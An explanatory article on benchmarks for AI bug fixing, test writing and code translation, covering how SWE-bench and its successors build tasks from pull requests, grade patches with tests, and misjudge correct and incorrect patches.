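# Benchmarks for AI Bug Fixing, Test Writing and Code Translation

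## What these benchmarks ask a model to do

Benchmarks for bug fixing, test writing and code translation measure how well a language model works on existing software. Each consists of a fixed set of tasks and a grader, the program that marks the answers. A model might have to fix a bug described in a user's complaint, write tests that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should, or translate code into another programming language. The grader then marks the answer, mostly by running code. Much of the material comes from the public records of open-source projects, and the tasks are hard to understand without some idea of how such a project changes.

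### How a software project changes

A project keeps its code in a repository. GitHub, a website that hosts many open-source projects, compares a repository in its glossary to a project folder that also stores every file's history. Someone who notices a fault or wants a new feature files an issue, which is a written report with a discussion thread. Anyone can do this on a public repository. To address the issue, a programmer edits a copy of the code and submits the edits as a pull request. The project's maintainers review the pull request, may ask for changes, and merge it into the main version if they are satisfied.

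At the core of a pull request is a patch, a list of line-by-line edits. Suppose that a calendar program treats every fourth year as a leap year, and a user files an issue because it shows a 29 February in 1900. The patch might look like this, with a minus sign before the line that goes out and a plus sign before the line that comes in:

```
 def is_leap(year):
-    return year % 4 == 0
+    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
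```

The `%` sign gives the remainder of a division, so the new line makes an exception for years divisible by 100 unless they are also divisible by 400.

A careful programmer sends a unit test along with the patch. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one small part of the program and checks the result with an assertion, a statement that must hold or the test fails. The test `assert is_leap(1900) == False` fails on the old code and passes on the new, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. Another, `assert is_leap(2000) == True`, passes on both and is a pass-to-pass test. It guards against bad fixes. A hurried programmer might rule out every year divisible by 100, which fixes 1900 but breaks 2000, and only the second test would fail. Many projects run all their tests automatically whenever somebody saves a change to the repository, which is called continuous integration.

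The `False` in the first assertion is the test's oracle, its statement of the correct answer. *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, defines an oracle more broadly, as any source of information about whether a program's output is correct. That `False` had to come from somebody who knew the calendar, because nothing in the old calendar program could have supplied it. Finding the correct expected outcome is called the oracle problem, which *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) describes as a major bottleneck in automated testing. The problem matters a good deal when a model writes the tests instead of a person.

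### What an existing codebase adds

The tasks in earlier benchmarks were simpler. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems they wrote by hand. The model sees the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, often with an example or two, and writes the rest. The prompt contains everything the model needs. One problem is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, and some problems resemble easy programming interview questions. The grader runs an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem.

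*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives models whole repositories, with tasks drawn from merged pull requests in 12 Python projects. The average repository has 438,000 lines of non-test code. The average issue is 195 words long, and the gold patch, the human-written change that resolved it, touches about 33 lines on average. A model therefore has to find the lines that need changing, roughly one in 13,000, and the issue may not include their location.

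The new code also has to fit in with code that other people wrote. Jimenez and colleagues read 11 attempts by 2023 models and found basic Python that made little use of existing code in the project or outside libraries. The attempts mostly didn't match the project's style, for instance in how one file imports another. Many of the human patches also improved the structure of the surrounding code, beyond what the issue required.

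One of those attempts concerned Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. According to the issue, Sphinx formatted a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The researchers gave the model the full text of the files that the gold patch edits, which removed most of the search, and the model picked the right function. It then rewrote the function as though the setting were always on. A neighbouring function, which handles ordinary parameters, checks the setting first, and the gold patch does the same. A test that generates documentation with the setting off exposed the mistake. To catch errors like this, SWE-bench runs the tests for the repair itself plus a median of 51 further tests per task that check whether existing features still work.

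A repository of this size also changes how the model has to work. On HumanEval, a model could read a prompt and write its answer once. Jimenez and colleagues kept this arrangement in their first experiments, using a search program that selected files and pasted them into the prompt. Most later systems place the model inside an agent scaffold, software that lets it read files, run commands and revise its work over many steps. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes one such scaffold, SWE-agent, which provides a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, a search tool, and an editor with a built-in checker for faulty code. By contrast, the SWE-bench project compares models using a scaffold that provides little more than a command line.

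A result from such a system measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly. Sources define these terms differently. Anthropic treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, whereas Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and carries out its commands. The separate term "evaluation harness" refers to the software that runs the whole benchmark, including grading.

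### The three tasks side by side

Test writing comes in two forms. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reuses the SWE-bench tasks, but the model reads the issue and writes a reproduction test instead of a fix. The test should fail while the bug is present and pass once the gold patch is applied. In *TestGenEval* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024), the model receives a file of code with no bug report and writes a whole set of tests. The benchmark measures coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, and mutation score, the share of small planted faults that the tests detect.

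Organisations with programs in ageing languages such as COBOL want to translate them into newer ones, but rewriting by hand is expensive. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent about $750 million and five years on one such conversion. Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) cite this case in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* as a reason to automate the work. Their own tasks are far smaller and ask a model to translate single functions between C++, Java and Python.

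| Task | What the model receives | What it must hand back | What the grader runs | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a reported bug | The repository as it stood before the fix, and the issue | A patch | Fail-to-pass tests for the repair and pass-to-pass tests for older behaviour | New bugs that no test touches; readability, speed, fit with the surrounding code |
| Write tests, from an issue | The same repository and issue | One or more new tests | The new tests, first on the old code and then on the code with the gold patch | Whether the tests would accept other correct repairs and reject wrong ones |
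| Write tests, for existing code | A file of code | A set of tests | The tests on the code as it stands, then on copies with planted faults | Whether the behaviour that the tests assert is the behaviour anyone intended |
| Translate code | A function or program in one language | The same function or program in another | The translation and a reference version, on the same inputs | Inputs outside the chosen set; readability, speed, the customs of the new language |

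In bug fixing, the gap in the last column is partly about code quality. Jimenez and colleagues warn that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable code, because models often produce solutions that are less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones. Brand and Denain add that a patch can pass every required test and still introduce a bug that none of them covers. In the intended set-up, the model receives only the old code and the issue, not the gold patch or the new tests, so it cannot tailor its patch to those tests by reading them.

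When a model writes tests for existing code, the tests can treat bugs as correct behavior. A model that sees only the faulty calendar function may well write `assert is_leap(1900) == True`. This test passes and raises coverage, but it will fail when somebody fixes the bug. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call such tests fault-enforcing. They planted faults in 145 pull requests from three scientific and data-analysis projects, kept only faults that the projects' own tests had missed, and had a model write tests from the faulty code. In all three projects, the tests enforced the fault more often than they revealed it. The faults were small artificial edits, which may not behave quite like the bugs that programmers make. The experiment also followed the common practice of asking the model to revise each test until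 it passed on the code it was given, which causes much of the problem because it assumes that the code's current behavior is correct.

### Why graders run the code

An older way to grade generated code was to check whether it matched a reference answer exactly, or to score its similarity to that answer with a measure such as BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words or symbols two texts share. Researchers borrowed BLEU from the translation of human languages, where a sentence with one odd word usually still makes sense.

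Similarity to the gold patch doesn't show whether a repair is correct. The repair to `is_leap` could be `return calendar.isleap(year)`, which calls a function from Python's standard library. It shares very little text with the gold patch but is just as correct. Changing 400 to 300 in the gold patch alters only one digit, but the function then gives the wrong answer for 2000, which was a leap year. A similarity score would rate this wrong version higher. Lachaux and colleagues made this argument for translation in 2020, and counted a translation as correct only if it gave the same output as the reference for every input they tried.

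To see how much this mattered in practice, Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for their model's answers to HumanEval and plotted the correct and incorrect answers separately for four random problems. The scores overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. Chen and colleagues also preferred tests because programmers already use them to decide whether to accept new code. Similarly, the survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) points out that when a model writes an assertion, agreement with a reference assertion does not establish that the model's assertion is correct.

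Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A grader that tried `is_leap` on only 1900 and 2024 would accept the version with 300 in it. Anthropic notes that automatic checks can also reject valid answers that take an unexpected form.

Running code also takes much more setup than comparing text. A program may pass its tests on one computer and fail them on another that has different versions of the same libraries. Graders deal with this by running code in containers. Docker's *What is a container?* explains that a container is an ordinary running program with its own isolated set of files. It starts from an image, a fixed package that holds the code and everything the code depends on. Two containers started from the same image begin with the same files, even if they start months apart. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* lists the steps for grading a bug fix: prepare the image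 for the task, apply the model's patch, run the tests, decide whether the patch resolves the issue, and write the report.

The isolation also helps protect the machine from the model's code, which nobody has vetted. This protection is imperfect because all the containers on a machine share the core of its operating system. Chen and colleagues put an extra barrier between the generated programs and the host, and set firewall rules to block network connections the experiment did not need.

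### From 2020 to 2026

Lachaux and colleagues released their translation test set in June 2020. HumanEval followed in July 2021 and SWE-bench in October 2023. In 2024, SWT-Bench came out in June, SWE-bench Verified in August and TestGenEval in October. The SWE-bench project also moved its grading fully into containers in June 2024 and added SWE-bench Multimodal to its grading system in January 2025. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, remarked that AI companies still liked to cite SWE-bench when they released a model in early 2026. By October 2026, SWE-PolyBench, SWE Atlas and SWE-Bench ProMax had also appeared, and *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, cites all three.

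## Turning repository history into bug-fixing tasks

A merged pull request that fixes a bug already contains most of a benchmark task. The issue describes the problem, the old code is the starting point, the programmer's fix is a reference solution, and the tests submitted with it can grade other attempts. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench by searching the histories of 12 Python projects for such pull requests. They collected 93,139 pull requests and turned 2,294 into tasks, about one in 40.

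### The SWE-bench procedure

Jimenez and colleagues began their search with the 100 most downloaded packages on PyPI, the public index of Python libraries, as of August 2023. They preferred popular projects because these tend to have better documentation, clearer rules for contributors and more tests. They also checked that each licence allowed reuse.

They then filtered the pull requests without running any code. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, its text or commit messages named an issue that it resolved (for example, "fixes #24"), and it edited at least one file with a word like "test" in its path. This left 11,407 candidates.

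A script split each candidate's edits into a test patch, which held the changes to test files, and a gold patch, which held all other changes. The issue's title and opening text became the problem statement. The script put comments written before the programmer's first commit into a separate hints field, which the original experiments did not use, and dropped later comments because they might give the solution away. Jimenez and colleagues also made their own copies of the repositories, in case a project rewrote its history and the old version disappeared.

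The last filter did run code. For each candidate, it went through these steps:

1. Restore the repository to its state just before the pull request, and install it.
2. Apply the test patch and run the test files that it edits.
3. Apply the gold patch and run the same test files again.

Jimenez and colleagues dropped a candidate if any step failed, which generally removed about half of them. They then compared the two test logs and required at least one fail-to-pass test, since otherwise nothing would show that the repair had worked. They also removed candidates whose first log contained an `ImportError` or an `AttributeError`, which Python raises when code refers to a name that doesn't exist. Such an error suggests that the tests call a function that the gold patch introduced. A model or human programmer who solved the problem but gave the function a different name would fail those tests.

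| Project | Pull requests collected | Merged, tied to an issue, with test edits | Left after the test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Astropy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 |
| Requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 |
| Seven other projects | 37,325 | 4,361 | 690 |
| All twelve | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

The filters indirectly determined the mix of tasks in the benchmark. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies 37% of the tasks, and Django and SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, together supply more than half. The test runs kept over half of the candidates from Requests but fewer than one in ten from Astropy. The filters also excluded any bug that a programmer fixed without changing a test file. Some of the remaining tasks are new features rather than bugs. The labels that maintainers had put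 on the issues include 442 for bugs and 167 for new features.

The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the pull request edited, so a patch that breaks a distant part of the project can still count as a success. The median task has a single fail-to-pass test.

### A newline at the end of a username

The task `django__django-11099` is named after its repository and pull request number. It concerns Django's check on new usernames. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the check accepts a name ending in a line break, although it should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols.

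The check uses a regular expression, a pattern that text must match. The pattern was `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The square brackets list the permitted characters (`\w` covers letters, digits and the underscore), and the plus sign after them requires one or more of those characters. The `^` marks the start of the text and the `$` marks the end. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a line break that ends the text, so the pattern accepts `alice` followed by a line break. `\Z` matches only at the end of the text.

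Grosse proposed replacing both markers, `^` with `\A` and `$` with `\Z`. The programmer who took on the issue confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave identically here, because Django does not switch on the option that makes `^` match at the start of every line. The final repair therefore changes only the end marker:

```
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

Django has two such checks, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets, and its published source code uses `\Z` in both. Grosse's version would have been equally correct.

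Some sample usernames show how running the tests before and after the repair sorts them into two groups. Suppose that each test expects the right answer for one username:

| Username | Old check | Repaired check | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `alice` | accepts | accepts | pass-to-pass |
| `alice` and a line break | accepts | rejects | fail-to-pass |
| a line break and `alice` | rejects | rejects | pass-to-pass |
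| `al ice` | rejects | rejects | pass-to-pass |

SWE-bench stores these groups as two lists of test names, and a submission must pass every test on both. Each name refers to a whole test, which may check many cases. If one test loops over many bad usernames, adding the line-break case to the loop makes the entire test fail-to-pass.

This task is easy because the issue names the file, explains the cause and gives a working replacement, leaving a model almost nothing to search for or diagnose. Other issues contain far less information than a programmer would need, and the SWE-bench filters cannot separate the two kinds because none of the filters depends on what an issue means.

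### Screening tasks by hand

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI addressed this by having 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original set (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. The developers judged whether the issue gave enough information to solve the problem, and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They scored each question from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more meant the task was unfit for use.

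In one of the unfit tasks, `scikit-learn__scikit-learn-14520`, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they have missed something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and the test requires a warning in the exact words they agreed on in the pull request discussion. A model is given only the issue, so it would have to guess both the decision and the wording. The filter for missing names doesn't catch this because a warning message isn't a function name. In a good task from SymPy, by contrast, the issue gives an input that crashes the program, and the test checks that same input.

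Three developers reviewed every task, and OpenAI used the most severe of their scores, so a single objection was enough to remove a task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other defects, which implies that at least 31% had both vague issues and unfair tests. OpenAI concedes that using the most severe score was probably overzealous, and the true share of unusable tasks may well be lower. From the roughly 540 tasks that remained, OpenAI kept as many of the hard ones as possible and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

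The work took about 5,100 separate reviews and left few long tasks. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. GPT-4o's resolve rate rose from 16% to 33.2%. OpenAI found that average success also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which would result from removing impossible tasks but not from removing hard ones. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the set. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* attributes the decision largely to models' exposure to the tasks in training.

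### Longer changes and private code

SWE-bench Pro clarifies vague tasks instead of discarding them as Verified does. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), an announcement by Scale, the data company that built the benchmark, human experts wrote a clear problem statement and a list of requirements for each task. The requirements specify how the program should behave but not how to implement it. With these additions, the benchmark can keep long, complicated changes whose original descriptions were poor. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines across 1.7 files in SWE-bench.

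The rewriting removes part of the job, since a programmer who receives a real issue often has to work out what the user wants. The benchmark's paper, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), acknowledges that real tasks can be under-specified and suggests that running the tasks without the added requirements could be interesting. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken despite human checking.

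Scale also tried to find code that models had not seen. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public and come from 11 repositories, with far fewer tasks per repository than SWE-bench takes from Django. Scale chose public code with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, because it reasoned that AI companies probably leave such code out of their training data. Scale keeps another 858 tasks, from 12 repositories, unpublished. The last 276 come from the private code of 18 start-ups, and Scale publishes results on them but not the tasks.

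Keeping tasks private protects them from leaking into training data, but it also means that only Scale and its partners can examine 1,134 of the 1,865 tasks and notice any unfair tests.

### More languages and newer tasks

SWE-bench was restricted to Python partly for convenience. *SWE-Replay* (2026), a paper on making coding agents cheaper to run, describes SWE-bench Multilingual as 300 tasks in nine languages: JavaScript, TypeScript, Rust, Ruby, Go, C, C++, PHP and Java. Multi-SWE-bench is also multilingual. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists SWE-bench-java and SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds issues that contain images. Jimenez and colleagues found images in 2% of all SWE-bench issues but in 32% of those from Matplotlib, a plotting library.

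Each added language has its own installation tools and test result format, so the builder needs new software to read the logs. The filter for invented names also has to change. When a Python test calls a missing function, that test fails, but the others in the file can usually still run. In Go or Rust, the same mistake stops the test program from compiling, so the log contains no individual results to compare. Spreading 300 tasks over nine languages also leaves an average of about 33 per language, so one task changes a language's resolve rate by about three percentage points. That is too coarse for a close comparison of, say, a model's results in Ruby and PHP.

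A fixed set of tasks also becomes more likely to appear in training data as it ages. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that their procedure could be repeated on pull requests from after a model's training date. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench apply this idea. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), a paper on generating new tasks from old bug fixes, describes SWE-rebench as an automated pipeline that continually extracts tasks from GitHub and can draw its test tasks from repositories that the training tasks did not use.

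New tasks haven't had the months of scrutiny that older ones have. OpenAI's reviewers rejected two-thirds of the tasks that SWE-bench's automatic filters had let through, and a pipeline that relied on the same filters would presumably let similar ones through every month. Replacing tasks regularly also makes it harder to compare models over time. If a model resolves 40% of the spring tasks and a later model resolves 45% of the autumn tasks, the difference might come from the tasks. A fair comparison requires running both models on the same batch.

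### Tasks written from scratch

*DeepSWE*, from the company Datacurve, describes a benchmark of 113 original tasks, none of them taken from old pull requests. The tasks use TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust, and are set in 91 repositories of active open-source projects, so no single project dominates the way Django dominates SWE-bench. One task, quoted in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, concerns a small programming language called ABS. The language can already cut a section out of a list with `value[start:end]`, and the model has to add a step, as in `value[start:end:step]`, which could for instance pick out every second item. This task adds a feature rather than fixing a bug, and in that respect DeepSWE measures a somewhat different skill from SWE-bench.

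Each task is a folder with five parts: a settings file that names the repository and the starting version, the instructions, the files for building the environment, the hidden tests, and a reference solution. The task writers never submitted their solutions to the projects, so the answers do not appear in the projects' public histories. The tests are also new, and are meant to accept any solution that behaves correctly, whatever names it uses internally. The programmers who wrote the tests in SWE-bench, by contrast, had one particular solution in front of them.

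DeepSWE tasks require much more code than those in SWE-bench. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an independent overview, reports a median of 612 added lines per reference solution and 38 hidden tests per task. The median gold patch in SWE-bench changes about 15 lines.

Writing tasks of this size by hand is slow, which helps to explain why there are only 113. It also removes the check that mined tasks get when maintainers merge a pull request, because people who know the project have then judged that the change was worth making and the code was acceptable. In DeepSWE, the benchmark's developers chose the problems and wrote both the solutions and the tests. If they misunderstood how a project is supposed to behave, the solution and the tests may share the mistake, and the solution would still pass.

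### Environments and flaky tests

A version of Django from several years ago may need old versions of Python and other libraries, and its instructions may not specify exactly which. Much of the work of building a benchmark is recreating this software setup, called the task's environment.

Jimenez and colleagues tried several approaches before settling on one environment per release version of each repository. A separate environment for every task gave the best chance of a successful installation but took too much manual effort, while a single environment per repository was too crude because projects' requirements change over the years. They built each version's environment by hand, reading the project's documentation to find the right Python version, libraries and installation command. They based it on the latest task for that version, so an older task that needed something different could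 fail to install and be excluded.

Mistakes in setting up a task's environment can lower scores, since a correct patch fails if the tests cannot run properly. OpenAI listed unreliable environments among SWE-bench's three main problems. The later move to containers helped, but a container image does not remove every difference between machines. The research group Epoch AI reports using only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the ones it could validate on its own systems. If a benchmark distributes only the recipes for building images, a recipe that specifies the newest version of a library can produce a different environment next year. DeepSWE supplies finished images and keeps the recipe Datacurve wrote for each as a fallback.

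Even in a perfect environment, some tests are flaky, meaning they pass on one run and fail on the next although the code has not changed. A flaky test may depend on random numbers, the time of day, a network connection, or the timing of two tasks that run at once.

SWE-bench's procedure ran the tests once before the gold patch and once after it, so chance could put a flaky test on either list. A test that fails at random 10% of the time, whatever the code does, has a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) of failing the first run and passing the second. It would then look like a fail-to-pass test, although it is unrelated to the bug. The same test has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of passing both runs and joining the pass-to-pass list, where one correct patch in ten would fail it.

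Rarer failures add up too. Suppose a task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, the median for SWE-bench, and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs. The chance that all of them pass is 0.999^51, or about 95%, so a correct patch would still fail the task about one time in 20.

### Checks before a task goes in

A builder can catch many of these faults with three inexpensive checks, none of which needs a language model.

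The builder submits the reference solution, or gold patch, to the finished grader in the same way as a model's answer, and every required test must pass. If one fails, the environment may be wrong, the test may be flaky, or the solution and the tests may contradict each other. The task is unusable until the builder knows which, because even the reference solution gets no credit.

When the builder submits an empty patch, the grader must reject it. Every fail-to-pass test should fail and every pass-to-pass test should pass. If the grader marks the task as solved, either the tests do not detect the bug or the starting version already contains the fix, and a model could score by doing nothing.

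The builder runs both of these checks several times to confirm that each test gives the same result each time. The builder can drop unstable pass-to-pass tests, but must discard the task if its only fail-to-pass test is unstable. Even many runs can miss an unstable test. One that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row and a 12% chance of passing 20.

Building SWE-bench involved running the tests with and without the gold patch, which in effect covered the first two checks. The results were saved so that the gold patch wouldn't have to be run again each time a model was graded. This saves time but assumes that the tests behave the same on other machines as they did on the original one. Anyone who installs a benchmark on new hardware therefore has good reason to rerun the gold patches before testing a model.

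None of the three checks tests whether the model is told enough to solve the task. The scikit-learn task with the hidden warning message could pass all of them, because its gold patch prints the required words, an empty patch doesn't, and the result can be the same on every run. To find the fault, someone has to read the issue alongside the test and judge whether a programmer could have known the required words from the issue alone.

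## Grading a patch with tests, and how the grader errs

SWE-bench and its successors mark a task as solved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes once the grader has applied the patch. Write F for the task's fail-to-pass tests and P for its pass-to-pass tests. For a patch p,

solved(p) = 1 if every test in F and every test in P passes with p applied, and 0 otherwise.

The resolve rate is the average of solved(p) over all tasks, as a percentage. Patches get no partial credit, so one that passes 51 of 52 required tests scores zero, the same as an empty patch.

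Under this rule, adding a test can only turn solved patches into unsolved ones, so a builder who adds tests to catch wrong patches (false positives) risks rejecting correct ones (false negatives). Loosening a test can only do the reverse, which risks accepting wrong patches. Builders usually check that the old code fails a new task's tests and the gold patch passes them, but this does little to rule out either error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this check proves only that success is possible. Other correct patches may still fail, and wrong ones may pass.

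### Correct patches that the tests reject

The task `pylint-dev__pylint-4551` concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. Python lets a programmer note the type of a value beside its name, as in `a: str`, and the issue reports that pyreverse ignores these notes. The programmer who fixed this wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it, though the issue never mentions it. If a model makes pyreverse read the notes without writing a function with that name, the import fails, and so does every test in the file. SWE-bench's filter for invented names was meant to remove such tasks, but this one passed both the filter and the human screening for Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the source of this example, calls such tests narrow because they enforce one way of writing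 the fix.

OpenAI calls tests wide when they check something that the description leaves out. In `sympy__sympy-18199`, the function `nthroot_mod` takes three numbers, a, n and p, and looks for every x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues, and it also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description includes only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

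Tests can also require an arbitrary value. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django form field for dates that crashed when a user submitted an enormous year, month or day. Stopping the crash would resolve the issue as written, but the test also requires the field to return exactly `0-0-0`. For other invalid dates, the field already returned whatever the user had submitted. A patch that did the same here would stop the crash but fail the test.

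### How often this happens

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks in Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). About 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and seven had other problems. OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead of Verified.

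In July, OpenAI published an audit of all 731 public tasks in Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed. In one, AI agents inspected each task's repository and ran its tests, repeating the work several times before a researcher made the final decision. The result was 200 tasks judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts omit any broken tasks it missed. OpenAI estimated overall that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

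The July audit also renamed the two faults, calling narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second name places the fault in the task description rather than the tests. This is reasonable, since the SymPy task could be fixed either by adding the two missing issues to its description or by deleting the tests for them.

These figures seem to conflict with a result from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. As part of a larger study, METR asked maintainers of three projects to review 31 patches that the SWE-bench grader had failed. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers considered a failed patch valid for only one of them.

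Much of the difference comes from how each group chose its sample. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and broken tasks are more common among those. Suppose that 82 of Verified's 500 tasks reject every correct patch and the other 418 are sound. A weak model that solves 40% of the sound tasks fails about 251 of them plus the 82 broken ones, so broken tasks make up a quarter of its failures. A strong model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails only about 21 of them, so broken tasks make up four-fifths of its failures. METR's patches came from models of varying strength, the oldest from 2024, and the weaker models often fail because their patches are wrong.

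Zhang and colleagues observed this effect in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding models. Of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. They counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that a coding agent had written and run, although language models decided whether that fix reflected a reasonable reading of the issue.

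METR and OpenAI also measured different things. METR asked whether a particular patch deserved to pass, whereas OpenAI asked whether a task's tests would reject some correct patch. If a model wrote a wrong patch for a task with unfair tests and the tests rejected it, METR would rightly count the rejection as correct. METR's maintainers also judged patches by their standard for merging, so they would not have counted a working but badly written patch as valid. With only 27 issues, a finding of one in 27 is compatible with a true share of up to about 18%.

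None of this gives a rate for the whole of Verified, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes about OpenAI's sample. Aggarwal and Hu come closer. They used two language models to check, from each task's description and tests, whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. A task counted as faulty only if both models flagged it. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 100 of 112 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 good ones. It flagged 117 of Verified's 500 tasks (23%) and 258 of Pro's 731 (35%). However, the known cases were fairly clear, and the method's accuracy on borderline tasks remains unmeasured.

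Aggarwal and Hu then tested the flags by running code. They had a model loosen the suspect requirements in Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests on the flagged tasks, and 61% now passed. If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 best submissions to Verified would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. But loosening a test lets more patches pass whether or not the original test was unfair. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the regraded patches that the original tests wrongly rejected.

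### Wrong patches that the tests accept

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches that three coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request edited, so the study first ran all of each project's test files. This exposed 68 patches, or 7.8%, that broke something the project already tested. Resolve rates fell by 4.5 percentage points on average.

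The tool PatchDiff looks for faults that no existing test would catch. It prompts a language model to write a test that passes with the agent's patch and fails with the gold patch, or the other way round, and runs each test 20 times with each patch to exclude flaky ones. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

A difference from the gold patch is not always a mistake, because the gold patch may do things that nobody asked for. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and found 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct. The issues did not contain enough information to judge the other 51. From this sample they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' resolve rates by 6.4 points (6.2 in the abstract). The true figure is higher if any of the 51 are wrong.

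One of the wrong patches was for a SymPy bug in creating points. When a user switched off automatic evaluation and tried to create a point with coordinates 1 and 2, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates. This happened because, with evaluation off, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number returns a value that Python treats as true even for real numbers. The gold patch explicitly checks whether the imaginary part is non-zero, while the agent's patch skips the check when evaluation is off. Both patches prevent the false error, but the agent's also allows points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test tries to create such a point, which the benchmark's tests never do.

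*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 345 wrong patches that the grader had marked as passing: 169 in Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. Some passed because the tests were too weak. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn must handle missing data. The original test removes the x and y values from the same rows. An agent's patch dropped missing values from x and y separately, which works in that case. A generated test with only one x value missing exposed the fault, because the two lists ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

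The grader also recorded some test results incorrectly. It uses a short program, written for each project, to extract which tests passed from the log of the test run. Django's logs sometimes put a test's name and its result on separate lines, and the program then recorded a stray comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Yu and colleagues found errors of this general kind in the test lists of 271 of Verified's 500 tasks. In Verified, a corrected program exposed 79 wrong patches, nearly as many as the 92 that the new tests exposed. The corrections changed the top of the December 2024 leaderboard, where Amazon's agent had led with 55% against 54.2% for an agent called devlo. Both ended on 53.6%.

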